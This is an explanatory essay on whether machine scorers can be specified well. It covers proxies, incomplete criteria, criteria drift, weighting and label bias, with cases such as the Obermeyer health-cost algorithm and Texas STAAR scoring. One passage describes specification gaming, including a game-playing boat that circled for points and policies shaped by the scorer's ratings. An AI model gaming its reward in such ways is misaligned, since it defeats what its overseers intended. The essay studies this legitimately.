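# Can a Machine Scorer Be Specified Well Enough? Stated Targets and the Considerations They Leave Out

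## What is a machine scorer, and why is it said to pursue only its stated target?

A machine scorer is any algorithm that assigns scores to cases, such as essays, loan applicants, patients, defendants or the answers of another AI system. The algorithm may be a weighted sum on a spreadsheet or a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The people who commission a score want it to track some intended quality, such as good writing or medical need. A machine needs something more definite, so its builders give it a target to predict, match or check. Specification is both the work of turning the intended quality into a target and the result of that work.

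### Where the target sits

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three forms of automation: software that applies rules people have set by hand, models that reproduce people's informal judgements, and models that predict an outcome. Language models that score from written instructions are a fourth form, and the target is defined in a different place in each of the four.

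In a hand-weighted formula, people choose the criteria and decide how many points each is worth. The target is the formula itself, and a fact with no field on the form cannot affect the score. The textbook chapter describes a system that decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field recorded foot problems, and an assessor entered that an amputee had none because of the amputation.

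The target of a predictive model is a column of past results, such as whether borrowers repaid or whether patients returned to hospital. People choose the column, and the data then determine how much weight each fact about a case receives. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call decisions made this way predictive optimization. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such predictions from more than 13,000 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, with first-year grades as the target. Scores on the GRE, a standardized admissions test, substantially improved the predictions.

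When a model is built to reproduce human marks, its target is those marks. Texas uses an engine of this kind to score written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators first agree on sample answers that exemplify each point on the rubric, the written list of criteria for a score. Human scorers train on those samples. The engine trains on trial answers and the scores humans gave them, in order to emulate human scoring. The rubric therefore influences the engine only through the scores people gave when they applied it.

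A language model applying a rubric has its target in the prompt, the written instructions sent with each case, so changing the target means editing text. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (2026) describes such a scorer at Purdue University, where OpenAI's models rated about 1,200 statements of purpose for an undergraduate research programme from 0 to 3 under each of six headings. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) compares how four language models scored 12,100 English-exam essays with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version of it, and no rubric. Without a rubric, the target was whatever the model had learned in training to associate with a good exam essay. Training still has some influence when a rubric is present, since different versions of the model at Purdue followed the same rubric to noticeably different degrees.

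Virginia Tech changed the design of the AI reader that it now pairs with one human reader for application essays. It tried models trained to predict past essay scores before settling on three language models that vote on the score, according to an interview with its head of enrolment that COWC's *College Admissions News* reposted.

### Training, label and loss

Models that predict outcomes and models that reproduce marks both get their weights by training. Developers assemble past cases. For each one they supply inputs, which are the facts the model will have when it meets a new case, and a label, which is the recorded outcome or the human mark. The model begins with more or less arbitrary internal numbers, its parameters, and computes a score for every past case. A formula called the loss then measures how far the scores lie from the labels. One common choice is

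loss = average over past cases of (label − score)²

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually tweaking the parameters so that this number falls.

For years, a committee at a hypothetical scholarship fund read the applications. It weighed school records, hardship and promise, by which its members meant signs that a student would go far if given the chance. Real admissions offices weigh such things too. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) quotes an official at Stony Brook University on applicants who fell ill, lost a parent or looked after siblings: "All these things matter." The fund now replaces the committee with a model. The model's inputs are school grades and weekly hours of paid work, and its label is the grade average that past students earned in their first year at university.

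Suppose first that hardship is unrelated to both the inputs and the labels. The loss depends only on the inputs, labels and parameters. If someone randomly shuffled the students' hardship histories in the fund's records and left every other entry in place, the loss would be the same for every setting of the parameters. Training would go through the same steps and produce the same model, so hardship cannot have affected the scores.

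In practice hardship leaves traces. It goes with longer hours of paid work, and quite possibly with lower first-year grades. It then does reach the score, though only through what it contributes to the prediction. Say that training settles on this rule (the numbers are invented):

predicted grade = 0.8 + 0.7 × school grade − 0.02 × weekly hours of paid work

The model predicts a grade of 2.92 for an applicant who has a school grade of 3.6 and works twenty hours a week. It predicts 3.18 for an applicant with a school grade of 3.4 and no job, who therefore ranks higher. The committee would have counted the twenty hours in the first applicant's favour, but the model subtracts 0.40 for them, which may be correct as a prediction of grades. *Context is all you need*, a paper on bias in clinical AI, makes the general point that training captures the fact that a feature is informative but never the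 reason, so two features of equal predictive value and opposite moral standing "are, to the objective, the same feature".

If the fund had used the committee's old marks as labels, the data would have reflected whether the committee counted hardship for or against an applicant. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) observes that developers use human assessments when they have no directly observed outcome, as with diagnostic tools that learn from radiologists' diagnoses, but often discard human knowledge once an outcome is available. The fund likewise discarded the committee's knowledge when it switched to grades.

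The shuffling argument also applies to a hand-weighted formula, where a fact that is assigned no points cannot change the total. It applies much less well to a language model scoring with a rubric, because the model reads the whole application. A sentence about a sick parent may change the score even if the rubric doesn't mention illness, particularly if the model infers what the scholarship is for.

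### The claim that algorithms are literal

In "Algorithms Need Managers, Too", a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, Michael Luca, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argued that algorithms are literal, meaning that they pursue only the goal they are given. In one example, retold in RSM's *How to manage algorithms* (2021), a summary on a business-school blog, a company tells an algorithm to maximise click-throughs on its website. The site fills with low-quality clickbait and clicks go up, but customer satisfaction may well go down. The algorithm has met its goal in a way the company did not want. Another summary, Melnick's *How to manage your algorithms* (2016), shows that the article also covered predictions of how a job candidate would perform.

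"Literal" is a figure of speech, since a literal-minded person understands an instruction and declines to read past it, while a trained model has only its loss. Rudner and Toner distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer builds in (the design specification) and what the system turns out to do (the revealed specification). The literalness claim is about the gap between the first two, which here is the gap between what the fund wanted and what it built in. It does not imply that a scorer hits its target. A model that predicts first-year grades badly falls short of its design specification, but even a model that predicted them perfectly would not narrow the gap between that specification and what the fund wanted.

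Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan offered their point as management advice. RSM gives the remedy in two steps. Managers should state all their goals explicitly, including the soft ones, and add long-term goals to short-term ones, so that a shop which maximises orders also counts returned goods. This advice assumes that managers can list their goals, which a sceptic about machine scoring doubts.

### The sceptical argument

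The case against machine scorers, put as strictly as it will go, has four steps.

1. A machine scorer responds only to its target.
2. No target contains everything that a good human scorer weighs.
3. What the target leaves out matters to the quality of the scores.
4. So a machine scorer cannot be specified well enough.

The shuffling argument supports the first step for formulas and trained models, as long as "responds only to its target" allows other considerations to affect the score through correlation. It is doubtful whether the argument supports that step for language models.

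Attempts to write the target down support the second step. The textbook chapter lists what a college might want besides academic potential: athletic and leadership potential, a contribution to campus life, unusual experience, need. A designer can combine these into a composite target, but the result "quickly becomes unwieldy" and rarely gets much debate. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives a similar example from the courts. A human deciding whether to detain a defendant may consider that person's well-being, or whether anyone depends on them for care, while a prediction system usually covers a small number of outcomes. The paper mentions a name for the resulting error, omitted payoff bias. These examples show that people seldom produce a complete target, but they don't prove that one is impossible.

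The third step is a factual claim that holds in some cases and not in others. An omission does harm when it changes who gets the scholarship. If the students with the most promise also have the highest predicted grades, leaving promise out does little harm. Gaebler and colleagues found that test scores substantially improved their predictions but brought only modest academic gains once the predictions informed admissions decisions. A large change in what a scorer takes into account can therefore make a small change in the outcome, and this presumably holds for omissions as well.

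Another reply accepts all three premises but resists the conclusion. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, which shares two authors with the article on literal algorithms, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, not the prediction itself. For instance, they could set different thresholds for different groups. The fund would then keep predicting grades as accurately as it can, but admit applicants from hard circumstances at a lower predicted grade. This lets the decision take account of considerations that the score leaves out. It works for hardship to the extent that the fund can record it. Promise is harder because no one has recorded it, and the fund can't adjust a threshold for it without a record, so someone would have to read the applications again.

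### Well enough, compared with what?

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if the omissions matter enough, and that depends on what the machine is compared with. One possible standard is an ideal score that tracks the intended quality exactly. By that standard every harmful omission is a defect, and no scorer of any kind is likely to pass. The other is the human scorers whom the machine replaces, who get tired and disagree with one another. Until 2025 Virginia Tech had two people read each essay and, according to Virginia Tech (2025), called in a third only if their scores were more than four points apart on a 12-point scale. Its head of enrolment told Gecker that the AI "doesn't have a bad day". That is an advantage over human readers, but it doesn't show how close either comes to the ideal.

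People can also lose sight of a policy's purpose when they write its rules. The textbook chapter cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance, where authorities that set rules through deliberation gave veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent, even though helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim.

The Texas Education Agency's procedure requires its scoring engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and to produce a similar spread of scores. At least a quarter of answers also go to a person, as do those the engine scores with low confidence, and the person's score stands.

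*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores in the latest round, of which the engine had given 58% and people 42%. If the rescorers were right, all of these scores were errors measured against the ideal, whoever gave them. The figures are much harder to interpret as a comparison between the engine and human scorers. The human share of the corrections is surprisingly large if people score not much more than the required quarter of answers, but people also get the borderline answers, and schools choose which scores to contest. Corrections only doubled while requests tripled, which fits the explanation one school-accountability expert gave Menchaca, that more districts had learned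 they could ask.

The agency told Menchaca that scoring by hand would require four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

### Fixed cases and cases made to score well

So far we have assumed that the fund's scoring does not affect what students write in their applications. If so, a target that correlated with the intended quality in past applications will probably correlate with it in similar new ones, and the damage from an omission will stay roughly the same.

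Once applicants learn the rule, they can change their applications to suit it. Someone who leaves twenty hours of paid work off the form gains 0.40, enough to move from 2.92 to 3.32 and overtake the rival at 3.18, without being a better student. Others may pick easier courses to lift their school grades. The target has not changed, but the applications have, in ways that raise scores without making the applicants better. Both situations occur in the click-through example. An algorithm that ranks articles already written will favour the clickbait among them, and once writers see what gets shown, they write more of it.

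Rudner and Toner use the term specification gaming for machine learning systems that reach the stated objective in ways unrelated to what the operator wanted. In one experiment, a boat in a racing video game earned the most points by circling in a harbour. It repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race. They also describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that was given fish for bringing litter to its handler. It began hiding litter in a corner of its pool and tearing off small pieces to trade one at a time.

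Texas has some protection against the cruder tricks because its engine flags answers that are mostly repeated text or material copied from the question. The pressure is greater when the scorer rates an AI system in training. Developers have the system, called the policy, write many answers, the scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Such a scorer has no fixed set of answers to rate, because each new batch comes from a model already adjusted to the scorer's earlier ratings.

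## Why are the criteria for a score never written down in full?

The second step of the sceptical argument is that no target contains everything a good human scorer weighs. Economists and lawyers know a similar problem from contracts. A complete contract would state what the parties owe each other in every situation that might arise, but people hardly ever write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to pay $200 for a hundred pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete but has no provision for a hurricane that wipes out the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

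Contracts have been compared with reward functions, the rules that assign a number to what an AI system does during training. A machine scorer's target resembles both because someone sets it before seeing the cases it will apply to.

### Reasons borrowed from contracts

Some gaps arise because nobody thought of the situation. The scholarship fund might choose first-year grades as its label without considering that some students will spend half that year in hospital. The form that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems probably had this kind of gap.

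People leave other gaps on purpose to save money. The fund may know that a few applicants each year come from countries with unfamiliar grading scales, but decide that a conversion rule for every country isn't worth the work. Contract drafters likewise leave out a term when finding, evaluating and wording it would cost more than the term is likely to save.

A third difficulty is verification. Contracts leave out matters that a court couldn't check at reasonable cost, or that nobody can describe unambiguously. Similarly, a marker might want to reward an essay for honesty about the writer's own doubts, but has no way to find out what the writer really thought. In AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to a reward that no one knows how to implement. Language models can now be prompted to judge whether an argument hangs together, which earlier programs could not easily compute, but they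 still cannot determine from an application form whether the applicant really looked after a younger brother.

People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The fund could use a provisional formula for its first students and revise it once they graduate. It could also leave "exceptional circumstances" undefined and let an appeals panel decide what counts as cases come up. The fund could write a full rule today, but that would be unwise because it would fix the answer before the relevant facts were available.

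Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are no accident but "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A drafting error is something a more careful drafter would have avoided. Here, careful drafters stop too, because the next clause costs more than it is worth, or because nobody can check it, or because the information doesn't exist yet. The practical task is then to design the best incomplete target, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract. (Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and custom supply implied terms.)

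This strengthens the sceptic's second step, though there are exceptions. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, sets aside technical assignments in which students design a method for solving a class of problems. Markers can judge whether the method works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases, and these may be the only criteria that matter. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the philosophical position that no finite set of descriptions can fully capture what people value. Even if that is true, an essay mark has to capture far less than everything people value.

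### Criteria that appear during marking

Essays lie between these extremes. Sadler reports that the essay rubrics available to teachers commonly list 6 to 12 criteria, though he had earlier gathered more than 50 from published lists and could have collected more. He proposes a strict test: a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or construct an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on every criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion but still not good. Academics told him of both kinds of mismatch. Sometimes a marker can name a quality that is crucial to the judgement but missing from the list. Using it would break an implicit contract with the students, who were told what would count. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, so it does not show how often this happens.

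*Who Validates the Validators?*, by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), describes people discovering criteria as they worked. Nine practitioners built automatic checks on the output of a language model that extracted the names of things from tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most were. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs.

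That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could deliver. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who rated chatbot answers over several rounds merged and reinterpreted the stated criteria. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

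Two later studies suggest limits to the drift. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The overall ratings were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But across all the ideas they rated, the relative importance the researchers gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. Much of what looks like a change of criteria may therefore be noise or a change in leniency. However, the study supplied eight criteria from the start, so it could not have detected researchers adding new ones.

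The other study, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), shares several authors with the work that first described criteria drift. In its first part, 12 practitioners refined a language model's scores by chatting with the model. They also found their criteria piecemeal, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The researchers then built Attune, a system that compares cases and derives a list of criteria from the comparisons. Eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and education tried it. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted up to three, but the experts rarely went back to the list after this first inspection.

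So a list of criteria written after looking at the cases seems to stop changing fairly quickly, at least for those cases and over a session of 35 to 40 minutes. A list written before any applications arrive is much more likely to need additions. Neither study followed scorers through a long stream of new cases, where an unfamiliar kind of applicant might lead them to change the list again.

### Disagreements that a target has to settle

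A committee can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons. One member of the scholarship committee might favour an applicant who works twenty hours a week because hardship deserves compensation, while another might favour the same applicant because good grades under that load show promise. The members never have to settle this difference, but the designer of a scorer does. A scorer meant to compensate for hardship should give points for the hardship itself, whatever the student later achieves, while one meant to reward promise has to predict later achievement.

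Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (*Science*), argue that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been "implicit and obscured". Coyle develops the argument in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (Brookings), using examples such as emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. A government can set conditions for such loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back, but automating the decision means choosing one of these aims or giving each a weight. Likewise, people who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can agree on sentencing guidelines.

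Her main case is the algorithm that produced school grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. Teachers submitted predicted grades and ranked their pupils. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's grades from earlier years, and it downgraded many thousands of results, particularly at state schools in low-income areas. It left out small classes because they offered too little data, which spared many private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but hadn't announced this aim beforehand. Holding each school to its past results was unfair to pupils who had outperformed their school's record. After a few days of uproar, the government awarded the teachers' predicted grades instead.

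### Goods on a single scale

Even scorers who agree about what matters may refuse to say how much of one thing is worth how much of another. A score has to say. Suppose that the fund decides to reward paid work instead of penalising it, and adopts this formula:

score = 0.7 × school grade + 0.02 × weekly hours of paid work

Dividing 0.7 by 0.02 shows that one grade point is worth 35 hours of work, for every applicant and at every level of grades. The committee never had to name an exchange rate between grades and work, and its members could have used different rates in different cases.

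*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a simulation of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. One candidate rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. With a small penalty, the sickest patients get organs wherever they live, but livers travel further and deteriorate on the way. Setting the penalty therefore means deciding how many additional deaths to accept for more equality between regions. The researchers identified the rules that did better on one measure only by doing worse on another, and left policymakers to choose among them.

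A deeper objection is that the right exchange rate may not exist. For example, applicant A might have a school grade of 3.9, while applicant B has 3.4 and nursed a dying parent. The committee thinks neither is better. If A and B were exactly equal, then A+, an applicant identical to A but with a grade of 3.91, would have to beat B. Members who still don't prefer A+ to B must regard A and B as incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equal. No scoring rule can represent this. It must give A and B the same score, because neither is better, and it must give A+ a higher score than A. A+ then also scores higher than B, which the committee denies.

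If the fund has only one award left, the committee must choose between A and B as well. Wang argues that people can recognise such a choice as hard and deliberate further, whereas a system that maximises a weighted sum cannot tell it from a close but ordinary comparison. Some philosophers hold that a choice is hard only because we don't know which option is better. On their view, a correct exchange rate exists and the committee doesn't know it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that the data used to train AI systems on human preferences usually hide such difficulty, because people must pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable.

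A designer can keep some considerations out of the sum. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) recommends setting boundaries instead of relying on a single metric. When essay marks are added together, good presentation can earn credit for an essay that barely addresses the question, and a threshold rule would prevent this. But a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, as *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) points out. If the fund requires a minimum grade but has more eligible applicants than awards, it still has to rank them.

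### The case for writing criteria down

One reply is that targets are incomplete, but that forcing people to make uncomfortable choices is an advantage. Anyone who reads the fund's original formula can see that it subtracts points for paid work, object, and propose a different number. Nobody can do that with a committee's weighting, which even its members may not know.

Human marking offers some support for this. Holistic marks, which express one overall judgement, shift with the quality of the essays read just before and with what the marker knows about the student. Sadler, who is sympathetic to holistic marking, describes these faults at length. He also reports that markers with a list of criteria often decide on the overall grade first and then adjust the points to match, so the completed form is misleading about how they reached the grade.

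Explicit criteria helped one expert in Chopra and colleagues' study suspect a bias. After clicking on two criteria for essays about computer use, the expert noticed that essays on its negative effects tended to score 7, while those on its positive effects tended to score 8. The expert could then question the rule. Coyle writes that stating the aim could also have helped with the British grading algorithm, because statisticians might have warned of the consequences if the government had stated its aim beforehand.

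Coyle is nonetheless wary of the reply, because compromises often work only when people politely ignore the contradictions in them, and a published objective won't reconcile people who distrust the institution that set it. This objection is serious where a policy depends on a fragile agreement, but weaker for a scholarship fund, whose applicants have a fair claim to know why they lost.

The reply is also limited because readers can check a stated weight by looking at it, but they can notice a missing criterion only if they already know it matters. With language models, even the stated criteria may mislead. Attune's rules come from reasons that a language model gave for its comparisons, and Chopra and colleagues caution that such reasons are rationalisations after the fact. They treat the rules as a way to adjust scores, not as explanations of what caused the scores.

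### Missing, loose and misweighted criteria

"The target is incomplete" can describe three different defects. Laufer and colleagues separate values that a model omits from values that it includes but handles wrongly, and for scoring it helps to divide the latter again. Suppose, as a simplification, that the intended quality is a weighted sum:

intended quality = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is how well a case does on one criterion, and each w is how much that criterion matters. A target can lack a term, measure the wrong x, or use the wrong w.

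An emergency surgeon who tested Attune on simulated casualties noticed that the list of criteria included blood loss but not age, although losing blood is more dangerous for a child than for an adult. Until the surgeon added age, a rule that followed the list would have treated a child the same as an adult with the same injuries. A missing criterion does more damage once people optimise for the score, because they can neglect whatever it would have measured without lowering the score.

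One criterion in Shankar and colleagues' study was stated too loosely. All nine participants wanted no entities with hashtags in the output. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not extract Nike at all, while another wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. Both got the same code, which checked for the hashtag character and did what only one of them wanted. Adding criteria would not have helped, because the existing one needed a clearer definition. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions also tended to make a language model judge's scores more consistent when the prompt varied.

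Criteria can be present and apparently clear but wrongly weighted. An expert using Attune, for example, asked the system to give less weight to the number of relevant examples and more to persuasive reasoning. Changing the weights can fix this if the same weights suit every case. The surgeon doubted that they would in medicine, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury, and high blood pressure matters more in a pregnant patient. A weight that is right on average would then be wrong for many patients.

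## What goes wrong when the target is a measurable stand-in?

A designer who cannot fully describe the intended quality can look for something measurable that tends to go with it. Such a target is called a proxy, and the scholarship fund's first-year grades are an example. A proxy differs somewhat from the intended quality, and the harm it does depends on how large the difference is and whom it affects.

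### An omission compared with noise

Suppose the fund cares equally about two traits, academic ability and promise. Both are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r.

intended quality = ability + promise

The machine measures ability perfectly but has no information about promise, so its score is ability alone. The intended quality has variance 2 + 2r, and its covariance with ability is 1 + r. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the machine's score and the intended quality:

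(1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2)

A human reader weighs both traits correctly but adds noise, meaning variation that reflects nothing about the applicant. If the noise has k times the variance of the intended quality, the reader's score correlates with the intended quality at 1/√(1 + k). The reader and the machine do equally well when

k = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

| Correlation between the traits (r) | Machine's correlation with the intended quality | Break-even noise (k) | Correlation between two readers at break-even |
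|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.20 |

The last column is the one an organisation can check, by having two people score the same applications independently. If able applicants also tend to be promising, the omission does little harm, and the correlation between two readers' scores must reach 0.80 before either reader matches the machine. If able applicants tend to be less promising, even a very erratic reader does better than the machine. The researchers who rated the same idea twice for Zhang, Wang and Chen had a reliability of 0.59. If all their inconsistency was noise, and they otherwise weighed everything correctly, a machine that ignored half of what mattered would match them when the two traits correlated at r = 0.18.

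Averaging two readers halves the noise variance, so a pair can outdo a machine that would beat either of them alone. Averaging does nothing for an omission. The reason is easiest to see if the machine's score is doubled, which leaves its correlations unchanged:

2 × ability = (ability + promise) + (ability − promise)

The doubled score is the intended quality plus the applicant's surplus of ability over promise. That surplus is uncorrelated with the intended quality, so across the whole pool it does as much harm as noise of the same variance. But noise affects different applicants each time, whereas the machine always underrates those with more promise than ability. If many of them come from the same kind of school, applicants from those schools lose out every year, and a correlation calculated for the whole pool will not show it.

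### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more attention, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one such algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they also had the algorithm's inputs, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health records. Wang and colleagues identify the product as ImpactPro. Its maker, Optum, said in a sales sheet that it could determine which individuals needed special programmes.

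The label was total medical spending in the following year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed worse health among Black patients than among White patients with the same score, including more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer cut-off. They kept replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally healthy. This raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

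The score was close to fair as a prediction of spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate the needs of Black patients. The machine's target in the two-trait example only left something out, but this one also included an unwanted factor, how easily a patient gets care.

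*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this kind of bias as harder to detect than others. One reason is that developers usually test a model against its label. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

### What a different label changed

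Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The models' predictions were highly correlated. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% under the chronic-conditions model. But the share of Black patients in the top 3% was 14.1% with total cost as the label, 21.0% with avoidable cost, and 26.7% with chronic conditions. Labels that are closely correlated across a population can still give very different results for a group in which the link between them is weaker.

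Human review did little to help. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that random selection within each band of scores would have given at the same enrolment rates. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

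The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the fault. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The inputs and the training process stayed the same, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

That figure probably slightly overstates how well the repair worked, since the measure used to judge it resembles what the new label contains. Chronic conditions are also a proxy. They enter the records only after a diagnosis, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The programme was also meant for the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, and changing how sickness is labelled doesn't test that assumption.

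### Later checks for the same fault

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) re-examined the case in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using a synthetic version of the patient data that the original team released. They kept cost as the label and varied the inputs. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, while the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients for enrolment.

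More information made the score worse because it improved the prediction of the wrong outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. Living there therefore predicts more future arrests but fewer future crimes, provided the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending. A model that learns to predict arrests will raise this person's score when it should lower it.

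Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also state the condition formally. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy and Z an additional input. If, among cases alike in all other inputs, Z rises with Y′ but either falls with Y or is unrelated to it, then leaving Z out reduces the average squared error in predicting Y, assuming the prediction is linear in Z. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error, the usual advice holds and more inputs help. In practice, a designer can calculate how Z relates to the proxy but rarely how it relates to the true outcome, which nobody has recorded. For their own test on 25,918 felony arrests, the researchers had to simulate the offending.

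Some routine procedures now include checks on the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), which its creators tried out on models of hospital readmission, has users check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that compares candidate labels. It could identify the least biased of the three labels from the 2019 experiments using only 1,024 patients, but such a tool can choose only among labels that someone has already collected.

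Other models still get the older kind of check. *Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* (2024), a study of patients in the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, tests for bias in its cost predictions by comparing predicted with actual costs in each racial and ethnic group. That is the right test for a budget forecast, but the algorithm in the 2019 study did well on a very similar one. The Medicaid study also compares error rates for predicted hospital and emergency visits between groups, but these don't settle whether the model is biased either, because visits depend on access to care too.

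### Predicting behaviour and hoping for preference

In the health case, the same hospital's records contained a better label. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, discuss cases where no such record exists because the intended quality is a state of mind. Developers predict a behaviour, such as a click or a diagnosis, and hope that it captures a preference or a considered judgement. The title refers to working backwards from the behaviour to the mental state behind it. Sonar can work backwards from the time an echo takes to the distance of an object because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. No comparably exact theory explains how a preference turns into a click.

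Their imaginary example is a pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner loves crisps and has kept only small bags in the house to avoid eating too many. The pantry's records show crisps disappearing quickly, so it orders bigger bags, and then more of them. Its predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent, and more data would make them even better, but the owner ends up eating more crisps than they want to.

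Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern in an audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2022). The news feed, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, placed posts by Black friends lower for White users in the United States and posts by White friends lower for Black users. In India, it placed posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. But users showed no such preference when the researchers asked how much they wanted to see particular posts. Facebook's friend suggestions didn't show the pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this to people choosing friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

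The explanation is plausible, but answering a survey is also a behaviour. Some users may have said that they valued all their friends' posts equally because it seemed the right thing to say, and the survey would then be a second proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can measure true preferences, or even define them precisely.

Experts' decisions can differ from their expertise in much the same way. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but developers who train algorithms on their readings typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. A robot umpire trained on human umpires' calls would learn the rounded strike zone they enforce, although the rulebook defines a rectangle.

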